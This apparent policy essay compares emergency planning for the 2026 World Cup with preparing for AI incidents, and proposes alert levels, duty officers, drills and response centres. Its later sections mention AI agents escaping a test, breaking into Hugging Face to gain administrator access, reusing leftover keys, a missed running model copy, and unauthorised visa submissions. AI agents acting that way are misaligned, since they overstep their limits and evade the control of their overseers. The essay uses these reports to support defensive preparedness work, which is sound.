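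Planners start with a risk assessment. They list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each problem is, and compare the list with what local services can already handle. In Atlanta in July, heat illness is almost certain, and the city can prepare with cooling stations and water. An Ebola patient is very unlikely, but even one would need an isolation unit and a specially trained ambulance crew. Planners spend most of their effort on ordinary problems. Marcus Plescia, the health director for the county that includes Atlanta, called this "expecting the expected" in KCUR's *The World Cup vs. bugs, germs and heat*.

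WHO considers risk assessment crucial but finds that health planners still make limited use of the available tools. It also finds that in many countries, event managers don't coordinate well with the health sector, which fragments command.

Once the hosts know the risks, they choose a lead agency and find the money early enough to hire and train people. They hold a series of exercises, each more realistic than the last, and leave time between them to fix problems. Shortly before the event they open the command posts and operations centres, whose staff hold regular, often daily, briefings. Afterwards they close the centres and write an after-action report. WHO's *Mass gathering practical guide for simulation exercises and after action reviews* offers tools for the exercises and the final review. WHO's *Public health for mass gatherings* also recommends that hosts plan for a "legacy" of lasting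 improvements in health services.

Sierotowicz, a lieutenant colonel in the state police, describes New Jersey's security planning in *Inside the massive public safety operation behind the 2026 World Cup*. *Game on, Pathogens* (2026), a preprint, covers health exercises for New York and New Jersey. The table combines dates from these two sources with dates from Georgetown University and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

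| Date | Time to the first match | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About three years | New Jersey's safety and security working groups start to meet |
| January 2025 | 17 months | Hospitals and health agencies from every federal health region hold a tabletop exercise |
| June 2025 | 12 months | The federal health department leads a full-scale exercise, Tranquil Passport |
| Summer 2025 | 11 to 12 months | New Jersey hosts nine matches of the Club World Cup, a smaller tournament |
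| Late 2025 | About six months | Hospitals around New York can take part in "mystery patient" drills |
| May 2026 | A few weeks | Georgetown opens its Health Security Operations Center |
| 11 June to 19 July 2026 | During the event | Command posts and operations centres run the response |
| 31 July 2026 | 12 days after the final | CDC closes its activation |

### Who leads

In the United States, special-event designations determine much of the security planning. Cities and states submit upcoming events to the Department of Homeland Security, which gives each a Special Event Assessment Rating from 1 to 5. A level 1 event has national or international importance and needs extensive federal support, while a level 5 event is mostly a local matter. The ratings help federal agencies decide where to send scarce resources such as bomb-detection teams. For the highest-rated events, the department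 also appoints a federal coordinator as the single point of contact for local officials.

The president or the secretary of homeland security can go further and declare a National Special Security Event, as they do for presidential inaugurations. The Secret Service then leads security planning, the FBI leads intelligence and criminal investigation, and FEMA leads planning for the consequences of an attack or disaster. The department gave the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics this status in 2024, which gave the agencies four years to settle disagreements about their roles before the Games. But both designations are mainly about security, and neither puts a single agency in charge of protecting the crowd from disease.

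For the World Cup, President Trump created a White House task force and chaired it himself. CDC (2026) describes its work as part of the task force's structure. The place of local health departments was less clear. When Sports Illustrated asked a U.S. Soccer spokesman whether they belonged to the coordination structure, he said that was his "assumption" but he didn't know (*Why the U.S. Is Unprepared for a Potential Public Health Outbreak*, 2026).

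### Exercises of growing realism

In the January 2025 tabletop exercise, a patient with suspected MERS, a severe respiratory disease, arrived at a health facility near a World Cup venue. Participants had to work out who would do what and how information would travel from that facility to city, state and federal officials. Many regions were unclear about how the information would travel. They also didn't know how an ambulance crew would take an infectious patient across a state line, or where one crew would hand over to the next. One suggested fix was a single centre to coordinate the response to any outbreak that reached several states.

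Five months later, Tranquil Passport tested some of the same tasks with real crews. In the scenario, Americans caught a fictional "Disease X" at a watch party in Toronto. Teams had to bring them home in specialised transport and admit them to five high-level isolation units on the East Coast, including one at Bellevue Hospital in New York. The transfers generally went well, but the exercise again showed that handovers between states needed to be clearer and that everyone needed to know the chain of communication.

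The tabletop exercise had identified most of these problems in January, so five months had not been enough to fix them everywhere. The fixed date helped because planners knew they still had a year. They scheduled another tabletop exercise for May 2026.

The mystery patient drills tested a smaller task under more realistic conditions. In such a drill, someone posing as a patient turns up with worrying symptoms, and staff have to isolate the person and tell infection control. The hospital can then learn whether an ordinary shift would recognise the case.

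New Jersey's police had an even better rehearsal in the Club World Cup, where they managed real crowds and guarded four teams day and night. Sierotowicz calls it a successful dress rehearsal but stresses that it was much smaller than the World Cup. FIFA used the Club World Cup to introduce the Threat Reporting Exchange, an online platform for sharing security reports. The platform had between 500 and 700 users in 2025 and more than 4,000 in 2026, so many people working at the World Cup joined a system that others had already tried.

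### The security command

New Jersey set up separate command posts for stadium crowds, regional transport, intelligence and fan events. All reported to one Area Command Center, where federal, state and local staff worked side by side. Police1's *How police are preparing for 104 World Cup matches across three nations* (2026) describes screens there showing a friendly match in Orlando, a drone's path near the stadium and a watch party in Jersey City. Staff wanted to know how soon trouble elsewhere would affect them.

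In Kansas City, a security technology company lent its headquarters for a joint operations centre. Its president told Abundis (*South KC tech company helped power World Cup security across Kansas City*) that about 100 people, including police, firefighters, medical staff and transport officials, worked there over 42 days. He also called it the best setup of any host city, but his company sells the software the centre used.

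An FBI-sponsored International Police Coordination Center in Leesburg, Virginia, connected the host cities, and officers from all three countries staffed it around the clock. The threat platform also let people who had never met share information. In one case, a man who was turned away at one stadium entrance kept trying others. A security officer posted his photograph, and English police recognised him from similar behaviour in England. In another case, FIFA's staff identified a picture of a player with a bomb as AI-generated and posted a warning. When more such pictures appeared over the next two days, thousands of users already knew they were fake.

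### Health without a single command

Public health had no equivalent of the Area Command Center or the Leesburg hub with authority across the host cities, and local departments ran their own responses. *World Cup's hidden health operation*, by Your Local Epidemiologist, reports that New York City set up incident command to move staff from routine work and that many other cities opened the operations centres they use for hurricanes.

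The CDC held regular calls with officials from all 11 US host sites and built a shared dashboard of disease trends, heat and air quality. It already had fellows and field officers in state and local health departments, and its port health stations watched for sick travellers at the borders. But the dashboard was still "in final development" days before the first match (Neergaard, 2026, *How health sleuths are watching for threats like measles*), which left local officials little time to practise with it.

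The World Cup also affected many places outside the host cities. The National Association of County and City Health Officials held monthly meetings for local health departments, including those in the 21 other American communities where teams had base camps, according to *Supporting Local Health Departments in World Cup Preparedness* (Hess, 2026).

The most unusual part of the arrangement was the Health Security Operations Center, which Georgetown University ran with MedStar Health, a hospital group. Rebecca Katz, its director, wanted it to combine disease information from many sources and return it to local, state and federal officials. Its 22 staff worked in a former microbiology laboratory in Washington. They tracked wastewater tests, air travel, social media and anonymised hospital records, and gave host cities profiles of the diseases common in visiting teams' home countries.

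Your Local Epidemiologist, one of the centre's partners, points out that a federal agency would normally run such a centre. Katz told NPR (2026) that the public health workforce had shrunk and that some of its work was moving from government to the private sector. She received no federal money for the centre. She paid for it from research funds, foundation grants and the MedStar partnership, and companies donated data, according to CIDRAP's *Ad hoc organization relies on creativity, ‘scrappy’ funding to monitor public health* (2026).

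By the end of the summer, the centre had given 68 briefings and sent 34 situation reports to more than 1,200 recipients, according to Georgetown University's *Health Security Operations Center* (2026). These totals show that many people wanted its information, but not whether they acted on it. Katz told Sports Illustrated that the centre had no authority and could not send anyone to an outbreak.

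### How a warning was meant to travel

Fans follow their team, so an infection caught in one host city can show up in the next. HealthDay (2026) quotes Katz's plan for fans travelling from New York to Seattle. If her analysts saw an unusual illness in New York, they would send the data to Seattle's health officials before the fans arrived, so that hospitals there could prepare.

Measles shows how much time this might save. In *This year’s World Cup is testing the public health playbook*, Katz says the virus can appear in wastewater five to seven days before the first patient reaches an emergency department. Suppose a sample taken in New York on Tuesday contains measles, and a team that has just played there has a match in Seattle on Saturday. Doctors in New York might not see a patient until at least Sunday, after the fans have been in Seattle's stadium. If the test takes a day and the centre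 calls Seattle on Wednesday, hospitals there have three days before the match to remind staff of the symptoms and check who is vaccinated.

A wastewater sample can show that someone in the area is shedding the virus, but not whether that person is a football fan or a New Yorker with no plans to travel. Katz said there were no good playbooks for acting on wastewater signals, and her team was collecting case studies to help write them.

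One publicly reported warning from the tournament began when Katelyn Jetelina, who runs Your Local Epidemiologist, noticed people around Seattle complaining online about stomach trouble. She told the centre's wastewater analysts, who found a large spike in adenovirus, a common virus that can cause such symptoms. The analysts told the local and state health departments, which Jetelina said responded quickly and investigated.

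This is encouraging because it shows that officials will act on a warning from a body with no power over them. But the warning to Seattle was about Seattle itself, so it did not test the harder step of alerting the next city. The account also comes from the person who raised the alarm, and she doesn't say whether the warning prevented any illness.

Toronto's medical officer of health, Michelle Murti, told Sports Illustrated that her department didn't plan to share data with other host cities beyond the usual public health channels. Providence, Rhode Island, hosted Ghana's team and many Scottish fans who found Boston too expensive, but it received no host city funding because it had no matches. The Georgetown centre also collected data from places like Providence, which a system built only around stadiums would have missed.

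### Was the country ready?

Philip Huang, the health director for Dallas County, said in KCUR's article that being able to start preparing a year ahead was "a luxury for us" compared with many of the situations his department handles. His staff expanded wastewater sampling to cover the whole county and tested mosquitoes for more diseases. The American Prospect's *Public Health Officials Cross Their Fingers During World Cup* (2026) describes how they also monitored symptoms in hospital records in real time, because a cluster of similar cases can be visible before any laboratory has a diagnosis.

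Barbara Ferrer, the health director for Los Angeles County, also said her department was well prepared despite tight budgets and had managed big events before, including the 2022 Super Bowl. Most of her staff gave up their holidays for the month, and the department postponed some routine food inspections. In Philadelphia, deputy health commissioner James Garrow said that public health work normally happens locally. Federal agencies could help with an Ebola case, he said in CIDRAP's *The behind-the-scenes work of protecting World Cup fans from infectious diseases* (2026), but have a smaller role in heat illness or a measles outbreak.

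In the Sports Illustrated article, an infectious disease physician argues that the country was unprepared. FEMA gave the host cities $625 million for security, including training, background checks, cybersecurity and extra police. According to the article, public health got nothing. CDC had not assessed the risks of the World Cup nationally and told local departments to identify their own. In early June the federal system that monitors the air for biological weapons was still not fully working in Dallas.

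"Nothing" seems to be an overstatement. CIDRAP reports that health departments could apply for money from the security grants, and lists $725,000 for public health in Seattle and King County, $310,800 in Massachusetts and $961,424 in Los Angeles. These sums total about $2 million, which is 0.3% of the $625 million even if all of it came from the grants. Other cities may have received money too, but the total would have to be many times larger to weaken the basic complaint.

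The lack of a national risk assessment may have mattered more than the money. Dallas can judge the risk from its own mosquitoes better than CDC can, but no city is well placed to judge the risk of fans carrying disease from one stadium to another. The US military mapped which diseases might reach each American host city, and from which countries. But defence officials said they didn't coordinate their surveillance with CDC's dashboard or Georgetown's centre.

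### The Hajj and the case for one accountable body

Ziad Memish, who managed health security for the Hajj for years, was surprised that the United States had no single health command for the tournament. In Saudi Arabia, he said, data reached a central command centre every five minutes, and one chain of command acted on it. He doubted that many independent partners could do the job without such a structure, and told Sports Illustrated that "there needs to be one entity which is accountable."

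The Hajj is a strong example of planning for infectious disease. Every year it brings well over a million people together in a small area, and WHO links its rigorous risk assessments to the absence of a major outbreak in recent years. It has done worse with other dangers, such as extreme heat, which killed more than 1,300 pilgrims in 2024. The Saudi government said most of the dead had come without permits, so they had no official tents or buses for shelter. A central command that protects the people it planned for can still fail everyone else, and football fans camping on open land near Kansas City could have been in a similar position.

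Memish's proposal combines shared data with the power to give orders. Sharing data would have been fairly easy at the World Cup, and the Georgetown centre did part of this. Giving one body the power to command would have been much harder. Saudi Arabia hosts the Hajj under one national government, whereas American states hold most public health powers, and Canada and Mexico would be unlikely to accept orders from Washington. A more realistic version would give one body the duty to pass warnings between cities and confirm that somebody had received them. No one had that duty in 2026, so if a warning had failed to arrive, it would have been hard to say who was responsible.

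### What happened

The tournament went well by most published accounts. Annabelle de St. Maurice of the Los Angeles County health department reported in her slides, *Surveying for Diseases at Mass Gatherings*, that the matches there went "very smoothly", with heat and air quality as the main health concerns. In Kansas City, medical teams treated most patients at the stadium without sending them to hospital, according to the Kansas Hospital Association's *That's a Wrap* (2026). PAHO's *Beyond the FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) reports that Mexico City's alert system had processed 382 health alerts by the end of June and resolved 311 of them (81%).

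Measles and other infections spread little in Canada around the tournament, according to Gavi's *How Canada's vaccine infrastructure helped guard against infectious disease*. But Canada had about as many visitors as in an ordinary summer, when roughly 1.4 million people from abroad arrive by air in July alone. The limited spread might therefore be due as much to the tournament adding only modest risk as to good planning.

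These results don't settle the dispute over readiness. No dangerous outbreak tested the weak points that critics had identified, so nobody knows how well 11 American health departments would have handled one together. Much of the praise also came from the organisers. CDC announced its success on the day of the final, which was early because measles usually takes ten days or more to produce symptoms. None of these accounts is a full after-action report that lists corrections, who is responsible for them and when they are due.

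The most useful finding so far is that planners who count every available person towards the event will run short of staff when something else happens. During the World Cup, three fires and an oil spill drew health workers away in Los Angeles, and New Jersey's state operations centre had to handle eight other emergencies. Protests in Newark drew away hundreds of state troopers just as the tournament operation was starting. Planners therefore need to decide in advance which tasks to drop.

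Planners also have to decide what to keep after the stand-down. Katz estimates that her centre would need 10 to 12 people in quiet periods and 20 to 25 at full strength. She hoped to use it for the 2028 Olympics but was still looking for money. If the centre closes and reopens two years later with new staff, they will have to make contacts and learn to read the data from scratch.

### When the emergency is not the one in the plan

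The 2013 Boston Marathon shows how planning for an event can help with an emergency nobody expected that day. Two bombs exploded near the finish line on 15 April, killing three people and injuring more than 260, but everyone who reached a hospital alive survived.

The organisers had put a large medical tent near the finish, mainly for runners with heat illness, cramps and exhaustion, and its doctors and nurses began treating blast wounds within minutes. Ambulances were waiting nearby. Officials from many agencies had opened the state's operations centre in Framingham for the race and were already working there together. Massachusetts's December 2014 after-action report credited years of joint planning, training and exercises for much of the response's success.

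The report can't show how many people would have died without the planning. Boston was also lucky. It has several major trauma centres close to the finish line, the bombs went off near a hospital shift change, when two sets of staff were available, and operating theatres were less busy than usual because of a public holiday. But the tent and the ambulances were on that street because of the planning, and wouldn't have been there on an ordinary Monday.

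The response was weaker once it moved away from the race. Four days later, police found the two bombers in Watertown, a few miles west. Officers from many agencies rushed there on their own initiative, often with no clear commander, and the state's report criticised their lack of weapons discipline in the gunfight. Many of the same agencies had worked well together at the race on Monday, when they had assigned positions and a plan for the street where they were working.

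## Preparing for AI failures that have no known date or place

The officers who rushed to Watertown had no assigned positions because nobody knew beforehand that the bombers would be there. Most AI failures would put responders in a similar situation. They can still prepare, but they need substitutes for several things that planners of a marathon or a World Cup have automatically, starting with a deadline.

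| Feature | World Cup 2026 | AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Public years ahead | Usually unknown to the victims, though the lab may know when a risky test begins |
| Place | 16 host cities | Wherever the model runs and wherever its victims are, perhaps on different continents |
| Duration | 39 days | Anything from minutes to months |
| Who is in charge | Mostly settled beforehand for security, less so for health | Mostly unsettled |
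| Who is affected | Mainly fans, teams and host communities | Anyone who relies on the model or whose systems an agent enters |
| Warning signs | Disease trends, weather forecasts, police intelligence | Alerts inside a lab or odd results at a hospital, often visible to only one organisation |
| Funding | Grants for a single event | A permanent budget that has to survive quiet years |
| How one knows it is over | The final, plus time for late infections to appear | The lab has stopped every copy and the victims have checked their own systems |

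Responders can struggle to tell when an incident is over. As OpenAI found in July, a lab can miss a running copy of its model, and new agents can use keys that earlier ones left behind. A joint plan should therefore set conditions for standing down, such as confirmation from each victim and two more weeks of watching the logs.

### Nuclear plants: a known place and no date

Planners usually know neither the date nor the place of an AI failure in advance. By comparison, they know both for a World Cup, only the place for a nuclear accident, and only the date for an attack on an election.

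For more than 40 years, American nuclear plants have kept people ready for accidents that almost never happen. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made emergency planning a condition of a plant's licence. Every two years, each plant holds an exercise with the state and local authorities around it. The NRC evaluates the operator, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates the authorities. The exercise creates an artificial deadline, because everyone wants to fix known faults before the evaluators arrive.

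Nuclear plant operators have 15 minutes to recognise that a fault has crossed a written threshold and declare one of four emergency levels. They then have another 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities. The NRC tracks over two years how often operators get these decisions right and on time, and pays closer attention to a plant whose score falls below 90%. If serious gaps in preparedness remain four months after the NRC identifies them, it can shut the reactor down.

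The rules also require a plant's scenarios over eight years to include an attack on the site, an emergency that becomes severe almost at once, and one that releases little or no radiation. Crews who always rehearsed a slow leak would learn to expect one, and AI exercises need the same variety for the same reason.

High drill scores don't prove that a nuclear plant would handle a meltdown well, and no American commercial plant has had one since 1979. But the drill system does keep people practising, which is itself difficult. It works partly because plant operators can't refuse to take part, whereas no American law makes an AI lab's right to train models depend on passing an exercise.

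Labs would also struggle to copy how nuclear plants plan around a location. A plant's planners draw a zone of about ten miles around the reactor and list the schools, roads and hospitals inside it. A lab can list its customers, but it can't list all the other people whose systems an agent might enter.

### Arizona's election: a known date and no place

Arizona prepared for AI deepfakes (fake audio or video of real people) before the election of 5 November 2024. The office of Adrian Fontes, the secretary of state, held a tabletop exercise for election officials in December 2023, and the organisers used a deepfake of Fontes. The office later held sessions for other groups, including journalists.

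This kind of planning suits elections because their date is fixed. For example, a county official might get a call in Fontes's voice on election day, ordering her to keep the polls open late. She needs to know to hang up and call a number she already has. Her county can teach every official to do this by a set date and test them the week before the election. Speed matters because a correction issued the day after the election is too late for voters who stayed home.

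Attackers who target an election have to follow its calendar too, since a fake order to keep the polls open only matters during voting. An agent that escapes from a test could do damage on any day. Arizona's method therefore fits misuse aimed at a scheduled event much better than it fits control incidents.

### Tests and releases that labs schedule

Labs choose the dates of their own training runs, evaluations and releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test that OpenAI had set up and started. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. The department had no warning, but Anthropic could have checked when its tests were running.

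A lab could therefore plan its riskiest tests as events. The example timetable below is for a five-day cyber evaluation with some safeguards switched off.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 days before | The lab and government reviewers agree what would trigger a call to outsiders |
| 7 days before | The lab practises stopping every agent, and gives a duty number and the dates to the agencies that would respond |
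| Days 1 to 5 | An engineer who can end the test is on shift at all hours |
| Day 6 | The lab confirms that every agent has stopped and cancels the agents' credentials |
| Days 6 to 19 | Staff search the logs for contact with outside systems and notify anyone affected |

Labs run far too many tests to do this for each one, and hospitals would soon ignore frequent notices about tests that never affected them. The full timetable makes sense only for capable agents with reduced safeguards. A lab also wouldn't need to name the model, which would limit what rivals could learn.

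CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that a June 2026 executive order asks labs to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the review framework is confidential. Labs don't have to disclose whether they took part, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company submitted its Astra model.

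Reviewers could use the 30 days to check that the lab's duty officer answers the telephone and that agencies know which sectors will use the model first. Event planning suits a release less well after launch day, because people may use the model for years, with no set end date.

### Thresholds for starting a response

An AI failure can start on any day, so responders need rules for when to begin responding. Nuclear operators declare an emergency without waiting to learn why a pump has failed. The emergency levels proposed below for AI incidents are loosely based on the four used at nuclear plants.

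| Level | Trigger | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | An agent breaches a limit inside a lab, or a high-risk test begins | The lab's duty officer messages the agency's duty officer |
| 2. Call | Someone finds an agent in an outside system, two hospitals report the same fault in one model, or a lab can't confirm within 30 minutes that an agent has stopped | Both duty officers and the suspected victims, by telephone, within 15 minutes |
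| 3. Partial activation | An essential service loses a system, or agents have entered several organisations | Liaison officers for the affected sectors, online, within an hour |
| 4. Full activation | People are hurt or in immediate danger, or an agent keeps running after the lab tries to stop it | Senior officials, health agencies and every affected sector, within two hours |

None of these triggers depends on who caused the failure or whether the agent acted without instructions. Hugging Face could have started a level 2 call as soon as it recognised agents in its systems.

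Low thresholds produce false alarms, which are tolerable only if the early levels involve few people. Suppose responders make 40 level 2 calls in a year and only four are serious. If each of the 36 false alarms occupies three people for 20 minutes, together they take up 36 working hours. If each one summoned 30 people for an eight-hour day, they would take up 8,640 hours, and people would stop coming.

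### Duty officers, agreements and drills

Each lab and agency needs someone on duty at all times who can act without first finding a manager. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommends at least one government hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. In one of its scenarios, some lab employees also need the hotline because they fear that a new model threatens national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

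A shared number would also reduce the number of contacts to keep current. If about 6,000 American hospitals each kept a contact at five labs, they would have 30,000 entries to maintain. If the hospitals and labs all registered with one centre, the centre would have 6,005.

Once the right people are on the call, they need permission to share what they know. A data-sharing agreement, signed in advance, can list what each side will send in the first hour. The lab might send the agent's network addresses, the accounts it used and the times it was active, and the hospital might send system logs with patients' names removed. The agreement should also limit how recipients may use the data and for how long. It can't grant legal immunity, so it doesn't replace the information-sharing act of 2015. That act is due to expire again in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday,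 discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

No-notice drills can test each part of this separately. Someone outside the participating organisations picks a random hour and calls the lab's duty officer with a level 2 scenario. Most drills can end after ten minutes, but once or twice a year the caller should continue to level 3, so that people have to join online and exchange sample data. A hospital in the middle of a real emergency needs a code word to cancel the drill.

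A virtual operations centre suits an incident with no fixed place. It can open in stages as the level rises, and it needs a backup on separate networks. Some responders will still have to travel. The AI Action Plan, as Raunak and Cihon quote it, mentions "fly-away kits" for incident response teams, meaning equipment they can take to wherever the damage is.

### The cost of staying open

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 936 hours for a 39-day World Cup (39 × 24) and 8,760 hours for a year (365 × 24). A full-time employee is paid for about 2,080 hours a year and is available for perhaps 1,750 of them after holidays, sickness and training. Each permanent seat therefore needs about five people (8,760 ÷ 1,750).

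A World Cup seat also needs four or five people while the tournament lasts, but they return to their usual employers in July. A permanent centre has to hire its own staff. Ten permanent seats would need about 50 people. Katz wants 10 to 12 people for her centre in quiet periods, which could cover two seats day and night.

Opening a centre in stages avoids most of the staff hours needed to keep it fully staffed all year. Suppose a centre keeps one seat staffed all year, which takes 8,760 hours, and fills nine more during four week-long activations. The nine seats add 6,048 hours (9 × 4 × 168), for a total of 14,808. Staffing all ten seats year-round would take 87,600 hours, so the staged centre needs about 17% as many.

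The saving depends on other organisations releasing staff without notice, perhaps when they need those people themselves. The permanent officers also need real work between emergencies, or they will lose their skills. They could update the contact list, collect reports of near-misses and run the drills.

### The information-sharing centre and Gold Eagle

No American body does all of this yet, though several do or could do part of it. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), through which companies and agencies would exchange warnings about AI security threats. According to Cybersecurity Dive, finance and health already have such centres, but this would be the first for a technology rather than a sector.

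Nick Andersen of CISA said in February 2026 that a draft memo was moving between agencies and that there was no timeline, describing an "ongoing policy dialogue" (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). By mid-November there was still no public sign that the information-sharing center had launched.

Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't create "a separate, parallel group", but one with the same name already existed. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a body in Florida that is separate from the government's plan. In an emergency, a duty manager searching for "AI-ISAC" could easily call the wrong one.

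*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information-technology industry's centre, IT-ISAC, raises a different objection, that existing centres should do this work instead of a new one. IT-ISAC has an interest in not gaining a competitor, but the argument is a good one for hospitals, which already know Health-ISAC. An AI desk with a duty officer inside each existing centre might reach hospitals sooner than a new organisation would.

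In July 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. According to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, government and industry engineers check reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them, and the clearinghouse is meant to stop companies from duplicating work on the same flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

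Gold Eagle brings together labs and operators of essential services, which CISA's first AI exercise mostly failed to do. But it is designed to fix vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them, not to stop an agent that is already inside a hospital's systems. Its members could still easily exchange duty phone numbers. The White House hasn't named the companies involved, so a hospital can't tell whether the labs it depends on are among them.

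### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is an advisory group that has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its charter covers how organisations report AI incidents and how agencies could respond better under their existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Clayton put in charge of super intelligence task force*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

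Clayton has made incident reporting and joint response a central priority and says the force is considering mandatory reporting for labs. CNA reported that at the force's meeting on 12 November, members discussed national standards for reports from AI developers and ways for operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. These topics are useful, but the work so far concerns policy. The force's other named leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. A health official would be a sensible addition before the recommendations are final.

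The Justice Department's own task force, announced on 5 November, is the department's main contact with Clayton's group. It will also coordinate AI prosecutions and write guidance on them, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A lab's lawyers would want to read that guidance before letting an engineer speak freely on a level 2 call.

### Proposals for an emergency office

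In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed a more operational body, an emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's national security advisers. The government would also write plans for specific scenarios, with "triggers" for activating them, and hold regular drills. The unit doesn't exist, but the force is now looking at some of the same questions.

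The White House's pandemic preparedness office has been cited as an example of this kind of preparation. It also shows that creating an office by law doesn't guarantee it will stay staffed. Congress established the office in 2022, and by mid-2025 it had almost no staff.

The 2025 RAND Europe report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues focuses on how labs and governments could detect, escalate and contain a loss-of-control incident, and argues for agreeing on the warning signs beforehand. Its recommendations are still proposals, as is the standing "AI threat fusion center" that Hersman (2026) called for in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In American usage, a fusion centre is a place where agencies combine their intelligence. Hersman published the proposal on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced its breach.

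### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but as far as the public can tell, it isn't working yet. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were still creating a direct line for notifying each other of serious incidents involving their models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI safety risks when he met Trump on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

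In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and "who sits at each end". A domestic centre also needs a threshold for what counts as an incident, and a duty officer. The stakes are higher between governments. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, points out that it is unclear how one government would convince the other that an attack wasn't deliberate if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

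Even a good line wouldn't help until the lab had noticed what its agents had done and told its own government.

### Secrecy, antitrust and liability

Labs would be even more reluctant to hand over an agent's full record in a shared centre, where rivals would be present. Responders can start looking for an intruder with only the short list that a data-sharing agreement would cover, and the lab can show the full record to a few investigators later.

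Secrecy about the centre itself is harder to defend. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish its framework for testing models. If a response centre were as secretive about its work, hospitals couldn't judge whether to rely on it. Without revealing anything about a model, the centre could publish how often duty officers answered in time and how many corrections passed a retest.

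Competing labs also worry about antitrust law. While the 2015 act is in force, it lets them exchange information about cyber threats, but not about release dates or prices. Jointly deciding to withdraw their models would be legally riskier than exchanging network addresses. The centre can reduce this risk by passing on facts and letting each lab decide for itself what to stop.

Liability is a bigger obstacle, and a recent change has made it worse. In mid-2026, CISA set up councils called ANCHOR-CI, where government and operators of critical infrastructure can discuss threats. Their charter omits the liability protections that participants had under the previous arrangement, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said that industry leaders had relied on those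 protections to speak candidly.

The government could protect the sharing of warnings without excusing the harm. American aviation has done this for decades. Pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator then waives the usual penalty. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. A similar rule for AI could stop regulators from using a warning against the lab that promptly sent it, while a patient harmed by the agent could still sue. This would fit Clayton's view that a company is responsible for what its product does.

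### Capture by the labs

A centre would need the labs' engineers to explain what an agent had done, and it might also need the labs' money, because public funding is unreliable. The Department of Homeland Security suspended money that Congress had set aside for the centre through which states, towns and tribes share cyber warnings, according to a letter from Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, published by Senate Democrats. Schumer also asked for a national plan for responding to AI-enabled hacking by 1 July 2026. Senator Warner's office (2026) published a similar letter urging the department to restore the money and CISA's budget.

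If labs filled the gap with donations, they could threaten to stop paying whenever the centre criticised them. Nuclear regulation has a better model. Plant operators pay fees that cover FEMA's work on exercises around their plants, but they don't choose the evaluators or write the findings. Labs could likewise pay a compulsory fee, and hospitals and utilities could hold enough seats on the centre's board to outvote the labs.

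The government would still depend on the labs' knowledge. Wasil and colleagues suggest placing government auditors inside the companies, modelled on the NRC inspectors who work at each nuclear plant. An auditor who already knew a lab's systems could check its account of an incident on the first day. But auditors who spend years in one company's offices may adopt its views, so the government would need to rotate them.

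### Coordinating at the speed of agents

People may be too slow to respond once an incident begins. Michael Duffy, the acting chief of information security for the US government, argued in October for earlier preparation, saying that "we don't have the time to quickly pivot when something happens", according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. The council of agency security chiefs is preparing for its second governmentwide tabletop exercise. Duffy also expects some decisions to move gradually from people to machines.

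The agents at Hugging Face took hours to gain administrator access, so a telephone call within 15 minutes would have been fast enough to interrupt them if someone had noticed them. Future agents may need only minutes, in which case the lab's software would have to shut them down and the victim's software would have to block them.

Even if an AI agent stops before anyone joins the response call, the consequences can develop over weeks, as the blood shortage did after the Synnovis attack. An operations centre can still help people deal with them.

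Labs could also automate the first warning. A lab's monitoring system could send the agent's network addresses to hospitals in a standard format, and the hospitals' firewalls could block those addresses within seconds. But a mistaken or forged warning could cut a hospital off from a service it needs, and an agent that had taken over the lab's account could send a forged one. Automatic blocks should therefore exclude services that patients depend on and expire after an hour unless a person renews them.
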